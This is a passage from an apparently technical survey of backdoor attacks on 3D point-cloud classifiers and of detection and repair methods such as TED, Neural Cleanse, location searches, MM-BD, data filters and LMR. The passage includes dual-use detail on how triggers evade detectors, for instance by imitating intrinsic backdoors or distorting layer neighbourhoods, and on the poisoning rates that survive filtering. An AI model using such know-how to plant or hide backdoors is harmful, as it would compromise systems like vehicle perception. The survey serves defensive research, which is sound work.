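Transformation triggers and SRBA affect points all over the object, so the important points are scattered, as they are on a clean object. These comparisons rest on pictures of example objects, not on detection rates, so they don't show how often an automatic rule would succeed, even for the ball. SentiNet, an image detector from 2018, automates the idea. It finds the most influential region of an image and pastes it onto other images to see whether their class changes. In Mo and colleagues' experiments, it caught only 3% to 7% of images with the SSDT trigger, which isn't confined to one region and can't be reused on other images.

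Bian and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM could be used when a ball lies too close to the object for outlier removal to work. They also noticed that a backdoored model gave distorted Grad-CAM maps for some clean objects. Such distortion might be a sign that a model is backdoored, but they show it only in a few examples.

Reversing the sign of the gradients made the map highlight the parts of the object that counted against the target class, and these matched the object's original features. The backdoored network had still detected the original shape, but the trigger had outweighed it.

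### Following an input through the network's layers

Mo and colleagues' own detector, topological evolution dynamics (TED), looks for this conflict between the original object and the predicted class. A triggered image should resemble its true class in the network's early layers and move towards the target class only in later layers.

TED stores some clean samples and their internal features. For each new input, it sorts the stored samples at every layer by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. Over four layers, the ranks might be 1, 1, 2, 1 for a real toilet and 40, 25, 6, 1 for a chair with a trigger that is classified as a toilet. A standard outlier test then separates the two patterns. TED caught every triggered image in the SSDT experiments while flagging about 5% of the clean ones. Unlike PointCRT, it needs access to the network's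 internal features, but it doesn't need examples of the trigger.

Mo and colleagues evaluated TED on text and images (handwritten digits, small colour photographs and traffic signs), but not on 3D data. Applying it to point clouds would require one change, because the early layers of a network such as PointNet produce an unordered set of feature lists for each object instead of a single list. Max-pooling the features at every layer would produce that single list.

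In principle, TED could also detect transformation triggers, since a chair turned by 10° should still lie near other chairs in the early layers. Nobody appears to have tested this, and PointNet may have too few layers for a gradual shift to appear. *TED-LaST* (2025), a follow-up that aims to strengthen the method, warns that attackers can weaken TED's detection by deliberately distorting these neighbour relationships across the layers.

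## Searching a trained model for a hidden trigger location

PointCRT and TED can act only when a triggered input arrives. Someone who downloads a 3D classifier may want to know whether it has a backdoor before using it. Trigger reverse-engineering checks for one by searching the trained model for a small input change that would act as a trigger. If the search finds a backdoor, the user can reject the model or retrain it.

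### Neural Cleanse and the smallest mask

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known search of this kind, for image classifiers. Images normally need large changes before a model assigns all of them to the same target class, because they have little in common. In a model with a backdoor, adding the trigger to any image is enough, so the smallest change that works on every image can be no larger than the trigger, which attackers keep small to avoid notice.

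Neural Cleanse describes a change by a mask m and a pattern Δ. For the pixel in row i and column j,

x′ᵢⱼ = (1 − mᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between blend the two. For each class t, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ Σ mᵢⱼ

over a set of clean images. The first term is the model's error if t were the right answer, and the second is the size of the mask. The program adjusts λ as it goes so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class t. This gives one mask size per class.

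An outlier test then measures how far each mask's size is from the median size. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), and a class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 × MAD. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if seven classes have mask sizes of 15, 90, 95, 100, 102, 105 and 110 pixels, the median is 100 and the MAD is 5. The first class then has an index of 85/7.4 = 11.5, while all the others are below 1.4.

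Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models and six clean ones. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. In a traffic-sign classifier with a 16-pixel trigger, the search found a mask of size 14.71 in the same corner as the trigger. The method also detected the backdoors in two face-recognition models whose attackers had designed the trigger around particular neurons, but the masks it found were in a different part of the image from the real triggers and about six and eleven times smaller.

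Neural Cleanse can find only triggers that its formula can express. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) ran it on CIFAR-10 models with ten clean images per class. It caught 77% to 97% of the backdoors whose trigger replaced a patch of pixels, but only 37% to 57% of those whose trigger slightly changed a single pixel. It also wrongly flagged 43% of the clean models.

### Why the mask doesn't carry over to points

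A point cloud has no pixel grid or fixed order of points for the mask to index. The formula also overwrites existing values, whereas a ball trigger adds new points. Counting trigger points in place of measuring mask size wouldn't separate backdoored classes from ordinary ones, because one added point can sometimes change a prediction.

The search range is also a problem because coordinates have no limits. A search that only rewarded misclassification could return a location far from the object that no attacker would use. PCBA, the cluster attack, needs a trigger close enough for a scanner to record it as part of the object. Distance from the object is therefore a natural replacement for mask size.

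The third difficulty is that the search may have no useful answer. Neural Cleanse can always use a mask that replaces the whole image with a picture of the target class, but inserting a point can't hide the original object. For many pairs of classes, there may be no location reasonably close to the source objects where an added point would make the model classify most of them as the target class.

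PCBA fools the model only on objects from one source class, so a search for a change that moves every class to the target, as in Neural Cleanse, could easily miss the trigger. Some image methods therefore search each ordered pair of source and target classes separately. For 40 classes, that means 40 × 39 = 1,560 searches, many of which have no nearby solution.

### Finding the closest point that changes the answer

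Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks against Point Cloud Classifiers*, redesigned the search to work on point clouds. Their detector was the first for 3D models that doesn't need the training set. The team had built PCBA earlier that year and presented the detector at ICASSP in 2022. Because the location of PCBA's cluster matters more than its shape, the detector ignores the shape and inserts a single point.

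It also does not specify a target class at first. For each source class s, it searches for the location c closest to that class's objects where an added point makes the model misclassify at least 90% of them. Any wrong class counts, which reduces the number of searches to 40, one per source class, and makes each search more likely to succeed.

The 90% condition is a count, and a count changes in jumps, so it gives a gradient method no direction to follow. The detector instead minimises

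L(c) = Σ [ h(s) − max h(k) ] + λ Σ d(c, X)

Both sums run over the clean samples X of class s. Here h(k) is the model's raw score for class k after the point is added to the cloud, the maximum is over all classes except s, and d(c, X) is the distance from c to the nearest point of X. The first sum falls as the highest wrong-class score rises relative to the score for s, and the second falls as the point moves closer to the objects.

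The search starts at a random location and moves the point in small steps. After each step, it checks what share of the samples the model misclassifies. If the share is at least 90%, it multiplies λ by 1.5, which pulls the point inwards. Otherwise, it divides λ by 1.5, which gives more weight to causing misclassifications. The point therefore tends to stay near the distance at which the misclassifications begin, and the search keeps the closest location that met the 90% threshold. Each search uses ten random starts, with up to 3,000 steps from each.

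The detector then estimates the target class as the most common wrong prediction across the samples. Suppose the defender has ten chairs, and the point found for that class makes the model classify eight of them as toilets and one as a sofa. The detector now has a candidate pair, with chair as the source and toilet as the target, without testing the other 38 possible targets one by one.

### Intrinsic backdoors

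Flagging every class whose location is unusually close would also flag some clean models. These models have an intrinsic backdoor, a small change that makes the model confuse two classes even though nobody planted it. For example, if a model tells cones from lamps mainly by whether there are points above the tip, one extra point there could make it classify most cones as lamps.

Xiang and colleagues expect that an intrinsic trigger location probably lies close to where the target class has points of its own, as lamps do above the tip, but that a planted one need not, because the model learned it from poisoned data.

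The other difference is that several locations may work for an intrinsic backdoor, because the two classes are similar in more than one way. Searching on each cone separately may therefore give a different location each time, whereas with a planted backdoor the searches should keep finding the attacker's location.

The detector therefore computes three numbers for each source class. The first, r_s, is the average distance from the estimated location to the source objects, and the second, r_t, is the average distance to the objects of the estimated target class. The third, w, measures how well the separate searches agree with the joint one. For each sample, the detector takes the cosine of the angle between the two locations as seen from the centre of the object. This is 1 if they lie in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It averages these values for each class and rescales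 the averages so that the lowest of the 40 becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The combined statistic is

r = w · r_t / r_s

Some invented numbers show how it works:

| Source class | r_s | r_t | w | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Intrinsic backdoor | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| No backdoor | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.53 |

The planted and intrinsic locations are equally close to the source objects, and only the other two numbers distinguish them. With ten samples in each of 40 classes, there are 400 separate searches. Each handles one cloud instead of ten, so together they add about as much computation as the 40 joint searches.

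To decide whether the largest r is suspicious, the detector fits a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive values, to the statistics of the other classes. It leaves out every class that voted for the same target as the top one, because a backdoor can spread to source classes the attacker never poisoned. If G is the fitted cumulative distribution and n the number of classes left, the p-value is

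p = 1 − G(r_max)ⁿ

This is the chance that the largest of n ordinary values would be at least as high. With n = 38, a value in the top 1% of the curve gives p = 0.32, since one class out of 38 will often be that extreme. A value in the top 0.1% gives p = 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the detector reports a backdoor.

### Eighteen models

The team tested the detector on nine of their own PCBA models and nine clean models with the same architectures and training settings. All were trained on ModelNet40, and the trigger was always the random sphere with matched spacing. For each class, the detector received ten clean point clouds that the model classified correctly and hadn't seen in training.

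The table gives the p-values for the full statistic and for distance alone (1/r_s). Each row pairs an attacked model with its clean counterpart.

| Attack | Full: attacked | Full: clean | Distance: attacked | Distance: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair → toilet, PointNet | 0.003 | 0.38 | 0.006 | 0.36 |
| Vase → curtain, PointNet | <0.001 | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| Laptop → chair, PointNet | <0.001 | 0.20 | <0.001 | 0.33 |
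| Night stand → table, PointNet | <0.001 | 0.22 | <0.001 | 0.026 |
| Sofa → monitor, PointNet | 0.054 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Cone → lamp, PointNet | <0.001 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.016 |
| Airplane → wardrobe, PointNet | <0.001 | 0.093 | 0.004 | 0.097 |
| Chair → toilet, PointNet++ | <0.001 | 0.99 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Chair → toilet, DGCNN | 0.002 | 0.18 | <0.001 | 0.043 |

With the full statistic, the detector caught eight of the nine attacks, identified the right target class each time, and raised no false alarms. It narrowly missed the sofa-to-monitor attack, at p = 0.054. Distance alone would have flagged four of the nine clean models and missed two attacks.

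The detector needs both corrections. With r_t but not w, it would have raised two false alarms and missed three attacks. With w but not r_t, it would have caught the sofa-to-monitor attack (p = 0.014) but missed the one on DGCNN and flagged four clean models. Intrinsic backdoors cause misses as well as false alarms, because when other classes also have high values, the fitted curve stretches and the planted backdoor stands out less.

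The seven clean PointNets share a design and training settings, yet their p-values for distance alone range from 0.016 to 0.36. Intrinsic backdoors therefore seem to vary from one training run to the next, so a list of them compiled on one clean model may not apply to another.

The sample is small, so a detector that wrongly flagged 28% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of passing nine clean models in a row. Seven of the nine attacked models were PointNets, and every trigger was the same kind of cluster, at a location PCBA computed.

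Attacks on every class could make the statistical test fail. PointBA's ball makes a model classify objects of any class as the target. If the search worked as intended on such a model, up to 39 classes would produce votes for the same target. The detector would exclude all those classes from the comparison, leaving almost no data to fit the curve to. A defender could check the votes directly, since 39 votes for one class would be a strong warning, but the published test doesn't do this. The test also can't work on a two-class model, such as the vehicle-and-human classifiers that the team trained on KITTI for their attack paper.

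An attacker who knows the method could also imitate an intrinsic backdoor by putting the ball where objects of the target class have points. That would make r_t small and lower the statistic. PCBA already favors locations where the ball pushes the source objects slightly towards the target class, so the attacker might not have to give up much. The team didn't test this.

### Triggers with no location to find

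A model with a 10° rotation backdoor responds to the angle of the whole object. Adding a point doesn't change that angle, so the 40 searches would presumably find much the same locations as in a clean model, and no class would stand out. The same applies to backdoors triggered by deformations. In a 2026 review of attacks on 3D recognition models, Yang and colleagues named eleven and described only two, PCBA and PointBA's ball, as inserting points.

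For some of the other attacks, a defender could search for something other than a location. A rotation has at most three angles, each with a limited range, so finding the smallest rotation that makes the model misclassify 90% of a class should be easier than finding a location. NRBdoor, an attack that *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* uses for comparison, multiplies the coordinates by a 3 × 3 matrix, so the defender would have to find nine numbers. But a clean model trained on aligned objects may also misclassify some classes after a small rotation. The detector would then find intrinsic rotations instead of intrinsic locations, and neither r_t nor w has an obvious equivalent for rotations.

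IRBA is much harder to search for because each object moves differently, so there is no common displacement to recover. Gao and colleagues also designed it so that two people are unlikely to produce similar transformations. iBA rebuilds the object with an autoencoder, so the defender would have to search over the weights of a whole network.

A feature trigger such as SRBA does not change the points' coordinates, so searching for a location also fails to find it. If the attacker shifts the intensity of every point by the same amount, the defender has to find a single number within a known range, which is closer to the image problem than searching for any geometric trigger. If the attacker shifts the intensity of only some points, the defender also has to work out which ones.

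### Looking for an overconfident class

MM-BD looks for a side effect that a backdoor should have on the model's scores, whatever form the trigger takes. Its designers, several of whom also worked on the location search, built it mainly for images.

For each class c, the method searches for the input that makes the model most confident in that class:

M(c) = max over x of [ g_c(x) − max g_k(x) ]

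where g_k is the raw score for class k and the inner maximum covers all classes except c. This is the maximum margin. The input x doesn't have to resemble anything real. The search starts from random noise, changes the pixels to widen the margin, keeps them within their permitted range and takes the best result of 30 starts. The method then tests whether the largest margin is an outlier, again with a gamma curve and a threshold of 0.05. It doesn't need any clean samples.

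Wang and colleagues explain with a simple case why the target class should stand out. Suppose the scores are plain weighted sums of the pixel values and the model classifies every training image with a margin of at least τ. For a clean image x of source class s,

g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ

After the attacker adds the trigger v and changes the label to t, training also enforces

g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ

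Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves

g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ

The trigger must cancel the evidence for the true class and then put the target ahead by the usual margin, so on its own it favours the target by at least 2τ. This is only an analogy for 3D models, because real networks aren't linear and a ball of points isn't a quantity added to existing values. The more general argument is that the model overfits to the trigger because training repeats the same trigger many times, whereas the natural features of a class vary from object to object.

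On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected 77% to 100% of the backdoored models, depending on which of ten types of attack was used, and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. It also detected triggers that a search for a fixed patch or location would miss. It identified all ten models with WaNet, a trigger that warps the image smoothly, much as IRBA bends a shape, and eight of ten models with a trigger that differs for every image.

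MM-BD needs a strong backdoor. For a clean-label attack on images, it detected one of ten backdoored models at an attack success rate of 11%, six at 65%, and all ten at 94%. PointBA's clean-label attack on point clouds succeeds in 47% to 83% of cases, so MM-BD might miss many of these models even if it worked as well in 3D as on images.

The evidence so far suggests that MM-BD is not reliable on DGCNNs. In a test on ten clean DGCNNs and ten backdoored with the PCBA attack, it caught seven of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones. On speech recognition, it classified all ten models in each group correctly. If MM-BD couldn't distinguish backdoored DGCNNs from clean ones at all, a result at least as good as this would still occur about 3% of the time, so it probably does detect something. But if 10 of 100 downloaded models had backdoors, these rates would produce 25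 alarms, of which only seven would be correct.

Wang and colleagues suggest that intrinsic backdoors are the reason, and say that ruling these out in general is still an open problem. Unequal class sizes may also contribute. Wang and colleagues warn that a badly unbalanced training set can cause similar overfitting, and the ModelNet classes differ a lot in size. Max-pooling could be another cause. If the search can place all 1,024 points freely, each point can push different features to extreme values, which might produce a large margin for a class with no backdoor.

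The attacked DGCNNs in this test averaged 87.5% accuracy on clean data, compared with 91.0% for the unattacked models. PCBA caused almost no loss of accuracy in the original attack experiments, so these backdoors may have changed the models more than usual, and subtler ones could be harder to detect. An attacker who controls the training can also reduce the target class's margin, although the team points out that this takes a slow optimisation with a new search at every training step.

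Another way to inspect a model is to train many small networks, some with backdoors and some without, and then train a classifier to tell them apart. This method covers a collection of triggers instead of assuming one, but it can still miss a trigger outside the collection. When Wang and colleagues tried one such detector on CIFAR-10, it caught 83% of the models with one patch trigger but at most 10% of those with the one-pixel trigger, and preparing it took 32 hours. A version for point clouds could include rotations and local deformations in the collection, but it would require training many 3D networks.

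The DGCNN experiment appears to be the only published test on 3D models of an inspection method that doesn't assume a particular form of trigger, and it used only inserted clusters as triggers. Nobody seems to have tried MM-BD on a 3D model with a rotation or deformation backdoor, despite its success with warped images. Later attack papers have mostly left out model inspection. Ning and colleagues' December 2024 overview of 3D defences covers preprocessing, tests of incoming clouds and searches of the training data, but no method that examines the model itself. The supplementary tests in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026) don't include one either. *Mirage* (2026) considers Neural Cleanse but rules it out for LiDAR object detectors, because they return a varying set of boxes for each scene and there is no single predicted class for a search to change.

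## Filtering the training data and repairing the trained model

To remove a backdoor after finding it, the owner has to either delete the poisoned training samples and train again, or change the weights of the finished model. Researchers have developed many methods of both kinds for images, but have rarely tried them on point clouds.

### Signals in the training data

Most data filters train a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned samples, and then examine how the network represents each sample. If an attacker adds a ball to a chair and labels it "toilet", the network learns to predict that label from the ball rather than from the chair's shape. The network's internal features for this chair may therefore differ from those for real toilets.

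Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Mądry published in 2018, looks for this difference. It takes all the samples with one label and computes the mean h̄ of their feature lists h(xᵢ). It then finds the direction v along which the features vary most (the top singular vector of the centred features) and gives each sample the score

τᵢ = ((h(xᵢ) − h̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the highest-scoring samples, typically 1.5 times as many as they expect the attacker to have planted, and trains a new network on the rest.

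Suppose 100 samples have the label "toilet" and the network computes only two features. The 95 real toilets lie close to (1, 0) and five chairs with balls lie close to (1, 4). The mean is (1, 0.2), v points along the second feature, and the toilets score about 0.04 while the chairs score about 14.4. But v points in the direction of largest variance, whatever its cause. The five chairs add a variance of only 0.76 along the second feature, so if the real toilets had a variance of 1 along the first, v would point along the first feature and the poisoned chairs would score close to 0.

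Activation clustering, also from 2018, splits the samples of each label into two groups by their features. The groups tend to be similar in size in a clean class, so a much smaller group is suspicious.

Anti-backdoor learning (2021) exploits the fact that a network usually learns the link between trigger and target class within the first few passes through the data, because one simple pattern predicts the label of every poisoned sample. The method sets aside the samples with the lowest error at that point, about 1% of the data, and later trains the network to misclassify them, which weakens the link.

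### When poisoned samples outnumber real ones

Spectral signatures and activation clustering work best when poisoned samples are a small minority of their class, but 3D experiments often don't meet this condition. Gao and colleagues, testing IRBA, and Feng and colleagues, testing SPBA, poison 10% of the training set and give all the poisoned samples the same label. On ModelNet40, that is about 984 point clouds, while the average class has 246. The largest class, chairs, which is the target in Feng's experiments, has 889.

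In such a class, the smaller of the two clusters would be the real chairs. The spectral score also fails, because two groups of equal size lie equally far from their common mean. However, a defender who knows roughly how many chairs to expect could notice the attack just by counting labels.

PCBA, the cluster attack, poisons only 15 clouds. If the target class has 300 clean clouds, the poisoned ones make up about 5% of the clouds with that label, and v may well follow some natural variation instead. Anti-backdoor learning would set aside about 89 clouds, and at least 74 of them would be clean.

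### Tests on poisoned point clouds

Xiang and colleagues didn't test PCBA against any filter for training data. They thought the leading image detectors wouldn't apply because those detectors depend on the form of the trigger, so the only defense they tried was removing outliers from incoming point clouds.

Gao's team didn't test one either, but they plotted the features of their poisoned ModelNet10 data in two dimensions. The IRBA samples formed a cluster separate from every real class, even when training included outlier removal and random rotation. This is encouraging for both feature-based methods, although such plots can exaggerate gaps and don't give a detection rate. After the same preprocessing, the samples with ball and rotation triggers no longer stood apart, because the preprocessing had damaged their triggers. Cleaning the shapes first may therefore make poisoned samples hard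 for the filter to detect, even though their labels are still false.

Bian and colleagues measured how well two standard anomaly detectors find objects altered by their reconstruction attack, iBA. They added the trigger to 45 ModelNet10 objects, 5% of the data. One detector, an isolation forest, flags samples that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The other, a one-class SVM, draws a boundary around most of the data. They ran each detector once on features from a backdoored DGCNN and once on FPFH, the description of local surface angles. The table shows the share of triggered objects found.

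| Share of all data flagged | DGCNN, forest | DGCNN, SVM | FPFH, forest | FPFH, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.3% | 21.2% | 15.6% | 26.7% |
| 10% | 26.7% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 55.0% |
| 15% | 35.6% | 44.4% | 70.0% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 42.3% | 55.6% | 80.0% | 91.1% |

The best combination found about 41 of the 45, but it also flagged about 139 clean objects, or 16% of the clean data.

The network's own features did worse than a plain description of the surface, which is surprising because the iBA samples form a distinct cluster close to the target class in Bian's plots. One likely reason is that these detectors look for isolated samples, and samples in a tight cluster aren't isolated. The detectors also seem to have searched all the classes together, whereas spectral signatures and activation clustering examine one label at a time, so this result isn't really a test of either method.

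Bian's team also found that iBA works without the separation. The trigger barely changed the features at a fifth of its normal strength or less, but the attack still had considerable success.

Only Ning and colleagues have directly tested spectral signatures, using their SRBA attack, which shifts reflected intensity or surface directions. They used PointNet to compute scores for 3,000 clean and 500 poisoned samples from each of ModelNet10 and KITTI, and found no clear difference between the two groups. They do not report a detection rate or a comparison with a geometric trigger.

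The paper also doesn't explain whether the team computed one direction v for all the clean samples or a separate v for each label before pooling the scores. The clean samples must have come from several classes, because no class in ModelNet10 has anywhere near 3,000 objects. A single v therefore probably captured the difference between, say, beds and chairs. The result is stronger evidence if they computed v separately for each label.

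Feng's team tested a newer filter, FLARE (2025), on backdoored DGCNNs trained on ModelNet40. FLARE combines unusual activations from all the hidden layers, divides the samples into two clusters and treats the more stable cluster as poisoned. The method does not depend on the type of input. The figures in the last column are based on an assumed 984 poisoned point clouds.

| Trigger | Poisoned samples found | Poisoned clouds left |
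|---|---|---|
| Ball | 56.9% | 424 |
| 10° rotation | 62.0% | 374 |
| IRBA | 48.0% | 512 |
| IBAPC | 38.0% | 610 |
| SPBA | 29.8% | 691 |

Feng and colleagues don't report how many clean samples FLARE flagged. Without that number, even the better results are hard to judge, since flagging half the data at random would find half the poisoned samples.

Filtering at any of these rates would do little to stop an attack. SPBA still succeeded 96.3% of the time on PointNet++ when only 2.5% of the training set was poisoned, so a filter would have to find more than three quarters of Feng's poisoned samples to make much difference. In Bian's experiments, iBA kept a high success rate at a 1% poisoning rate, but the rotation trigger and IRBA became much weaker, so partial filtering would help more against those two.

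None of the five attack papers appears to test activation clustering or anti-backdoor learning, and no other published work seems to test them on point clouds.

### Poisoned samples with correct labels

A filter can look for both the trigger and the mismatch between shape and label in a poisoned chair labelled "toilet". Clean-label poisoning removes the mismatch. The poisoned sample is a real toilet with a ball beside it, so most of its features are those of a toilet, and a trusted second classifier would give it the same label. Anti-backdoor learning also loses some of its signal, because the network can learn the sample from its shape and may not learn it any sooner than other toilets.

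Clean-label attacks are also weaker, so a filter might need to find fewer poisoned samples to stop one. The rotation that Li and colleagues apply to each poisoned object could also make it stand out from its class again. Nobody seems to have run a filter on such data.

### Rebuilding or vaccinating the training set

A defender can alter every training sample instead of searching for the poisoned ones. Bian's team passed every point cloud in a poisoned ModelNet10 training set through an autoencoder and kept the labels unchanged. They expected the reconstruction to damage the attacker's trigger. They also expected that if it left traces similar to the trigger, these would appear on thousands of correctly labelled objects, which would have the same effect as rotation augmentation has on a rotation trigger.

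The best results came from a diffusion-based autoencoder that had learned from clean shapes:

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 57.8% | 93.6% |
| 10° rotation | 2.8% | 93.3% |
| IRBA | 6.5% | 93.8% |
| iBA | 21.6% | 93.4% |

These attacks usually succeed more than 90% of the time on ModelNet10, and no augmentation test brought IRBA's success rate as low as 6.5%. Bian's team think the autoencoder rebuilds poisoned shapes badly because it was not trained on any. The ball trigger still works best, perhaps because part of it survives as extra points.

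The choice of autoencoder matters a lot. When the defender used the attacker's network, iBA's success rate fell to 2.1%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 76.3%, presumably because the classifier had trained only on distorted shapes but was tested on ordinary ones. Processing the training set with IRBA's deformation left iBA's success rate at 96.9%. The diffusion model avoids both problems but needs clean shapes to learn from. Bian's team suggest training an autoencoder on the poisoned dataset itself, hoping it would still rebuild the rare poisoned shapes badly, but they haven't tried it.

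*Vigilante Defender* (Sundar, Li and colleagues, 2024), a poster at Purdue University's CERIAS security symposium, proposes a defence for people who contribute data to a shared training set. Each contributor "vaccinates" their own samples with harmless triggers. Contributors find these triggers by particle swarm optimisation, which moves each of many candidate triggers towards both the best trigger it has found and the best that any candidate has found. The search needs only the model's outputs, so contributors don't need its weights or each other's data.

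This probably neutralises an attack because, again, correctly labelled objects carry something like the attacker's trigger, though the abstract doesn't explain the mechanism. Sundar's team tested the idea on PointNet and DGCNN and report that attack success fell markedly with a negligible effect on accuracy, but the abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the attacks.

If the mechanism is the one suggested here, the vaccine has to resemble the real trigger. This is easier for a ball or a rotation than for IRBA, as Gao's test with random deformations showed. A vaccinated sample also looks much like a clean-label poisoned one, so a good data filter might delete both.

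### Pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-pruning, from 2018, assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that stay idle on ordinary inputs. The defender runs clean data through the model, records the average response of each neuron in a late layer, and removes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. The defender then trains the model further on the clean data, a step known as fine-tuning, to recover the lost accuracy.

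Fine-pruning might work on a PointNet with a ball trigger. Xiang's team plotted the critical points (those that supply the maxima in max-pooling) of 36 triggered clouds, and every cloud's critical points included trigger points. If the features that those trigger points dominate respond weakly to ordinary objects, pruning could remove those features. A deformation trigger adds no points in unusual places, so it may have to share its features with normal shapes. Nobody seems to have tested fine-pruning on point clouds.

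Pruning has a mixed record on images. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tested it against nine kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 1% clean data. The average attack success rate fell from 96.8% to 24.6%, but one attack that works on the network's internal features still succeeded every time. The success rate of WaNet, which warps images smoothly, fell to 1.4%, so a warping trigger doesn't necessarily survive pruning, although clean accuracy also fell by more than seven points.

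Fine-tuning alone may barely weaken a backdoor. In one of Yang's experiments, it lowered the success rate of a patch trigger only from 98.9% to 92.7%. The team deliberately chose a learning rate so low that ordinary fine-tuning would fail, so this result isn't typical, but it shows that a backdoor can survive further training on correct data. Clean samples don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model to ignore it.

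### Logit-Margin Repulsion

Yang and colleagues' Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR) makes the target class harder to reach from every other class. To find that class, the defender first trains the model to misclassify a small batch of clean samples until its accuracy is near chance. This suppresses the neurons for ordinary recognition but leaves most of the backdoor intact, so the model starts to favour the target class. LMR then picks the class with the highest average log-probability, which was the correct target in all of the team's image tests.

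The next step fine-tunes the model with a penalty on every clean sample from the other classes:

max(0, z_c − max z_j + 3)

Here z_c is the model's raw score for the suspected class c, and the inner maximum covers all the other classes. Suppose a clean chair scores 9 for "chair" and 7 for "toilet", the suspected class. The penalty is 7 − 9 + 3 = 1, and training pushes the scores apart until the gap is at least 3. A trigger that adds 2.5 to the toilet score would have changed the prediction before this training, but not after it.

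Two other terms protect normal accuracy. One is the usual training objective, which temporarily excludes clean samples of the suspected class, and the other penalises samples whose true class leads by less than 0.5. LMR then compares the model's last layer before and after this training and removes the inputs to that layer whose weights for the suspected class changed most. This should stop the backdoor from returning. Finally, LMR fine-tunes the model briefly to restore accuracy on that class.

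On CIFAR-10, LMR reduced the average success rate of the nine attacks to 0.5% and lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. On ImageNet photographs, it reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 94.2% to 0.7%. The tests covered three families of convolutional networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet-V2) and the vision transformer ViT, but no 3D model.

Yang's team report that 0.1% clean data is enough, and against two attacks even 0.02% cut the attack success rate to about 0.5%. These percentages are misleading for 3D because the datasets are much smaller. For CIFAR-10, 0.1% is 50 images, or about five per class, but for ModelNet40 it is ten point clouds for 40 classes. Five per class would require 200 clouds, or 2% of the training set, which is still modest and half of what Xiang's location search uses.

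LMR's formulas use only class scores and the weights of the last layer, not pixels, and PointNet and DGCNN have both. LMR reduced WaNet to 0.4%, so it isn't limited to patches, and in principle it could work against IRBA or even a feature trigger.

Finding the target class is the step most likely to fail in 3D. ModelNet40's classes differ greatly in size, and a model that is losing its ability to recognise objects might predict the largest class whether or not it has a backdoor. MM-BD, which also looks for a class that the model favours too strongly, was unreliable on DGCNNs. If LMR picks the wrong class, it builds the margin in the wrong place. A defender could instead take the target class from Xiang's search, which identified it correctly in every attack it detected.

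LMR also handles backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model. In one image classifier, the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time before compression and 99.99% of the time after half of the weights were pruned. LMR reduced the success rate after pruning to 1.5%, whereas fine-pruning left it at 83%. Robots and vehicles often run compressed models, so a 3D model would need testing in the form that will be deployed.

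### Backdoors that rule a class out

LMR assumes that the trigger pushes predictions towards one class. *PointNCBW* (2024) uses a trigger that pushes them away from one class, such as toilets, so that the owner of a point-cloud dataset can prove that someone trained a model on it. The owner alters a few objects from other classes, say chairs, so that their features resemble those of a toilet, then adds the trigger and keeps the label "chair". A network trained on this data learns not to classify objects with the trigger as toilets. To check a suspect model, the owner shows it toilets with the trigger and uses a statistical test to see whether it misclassifies them.

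A larger margin around "toilet" wouldn't remove this behaviour, since the trigger already pushes objects out of that class. An attacker could use the same technique to make a detector overlook pedestrians. The watermark is useful only if it survives the fine-tuning and pruning that a thief might try, so any method that reliably removed planted behaviour from 3D models would also erase such watermarks.

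### Repair without the training data

The safest response to finding a backdoor in a downloaded model is to discard the model and train another on data from a different source. If that is too expensive, the model can be repaired using clean samples. These are fairly easy to get for CAD-like objects because software can sample new point clouds from any 3D design. Clean street scans are harder to get, and someone has to label them.

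With those samples, the defender can fine-tune the model to ignore whatever the inspection found. If Xiang's search returns a location beside the chairs, they can add small balls of various sizes there, keep the label "chair" and continue training. *Neural Cleanse* repaired image classifiers this way, using the triggers it had recovered. If the trigger is a rotation, the defender can fine-tune on randomly rotated objects. For IRBA or iBA, they have no recovered trigger to train on and must use general methods such as fine-pruning or LMR, neither of which has a known result on 3D models.

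Knowing the target class reduces the number of objects to check, even if the operator doesn't repair the model. If the suspected target is "toilet", the operator needs to send only the objects that the model labels "toilet" to a second model or a slower check such as PointCRT. If one prediction in 40 is "toilet", this cuts both the extra computation and the number of false alarms to roughly a fortieth.

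## Driving scenes and 3D reconstruction

A self-driving car's LiDAR records the road, buildings and people in range as a set of points, on the order of 100,000 per scan. A 3D object detector finds and classifies the objects in this scan. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, size, direction, class and confidence score. The software then discards low-scoring boxes and overlapping duplicates. The number of boxes can change from one scan to the next, for example from two to fifteen.

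This lets an attacker do more than change an object's class. A trigger can also remove the object's box, shrink it or create a box where there is nothing.

### What the classifier defences lack in a scene

Most defences for 3D classifiers assume that each input is one object with one label. In a driving scene, each of them has a step with no obvious meaning:

| Defence | What it takes from a classifier | What is missing in a scene |
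|---|---|---|
| Voting (CloudFort, PointGuard) | one label for each incomplete copy | a rule for matching the boxes in different copies |
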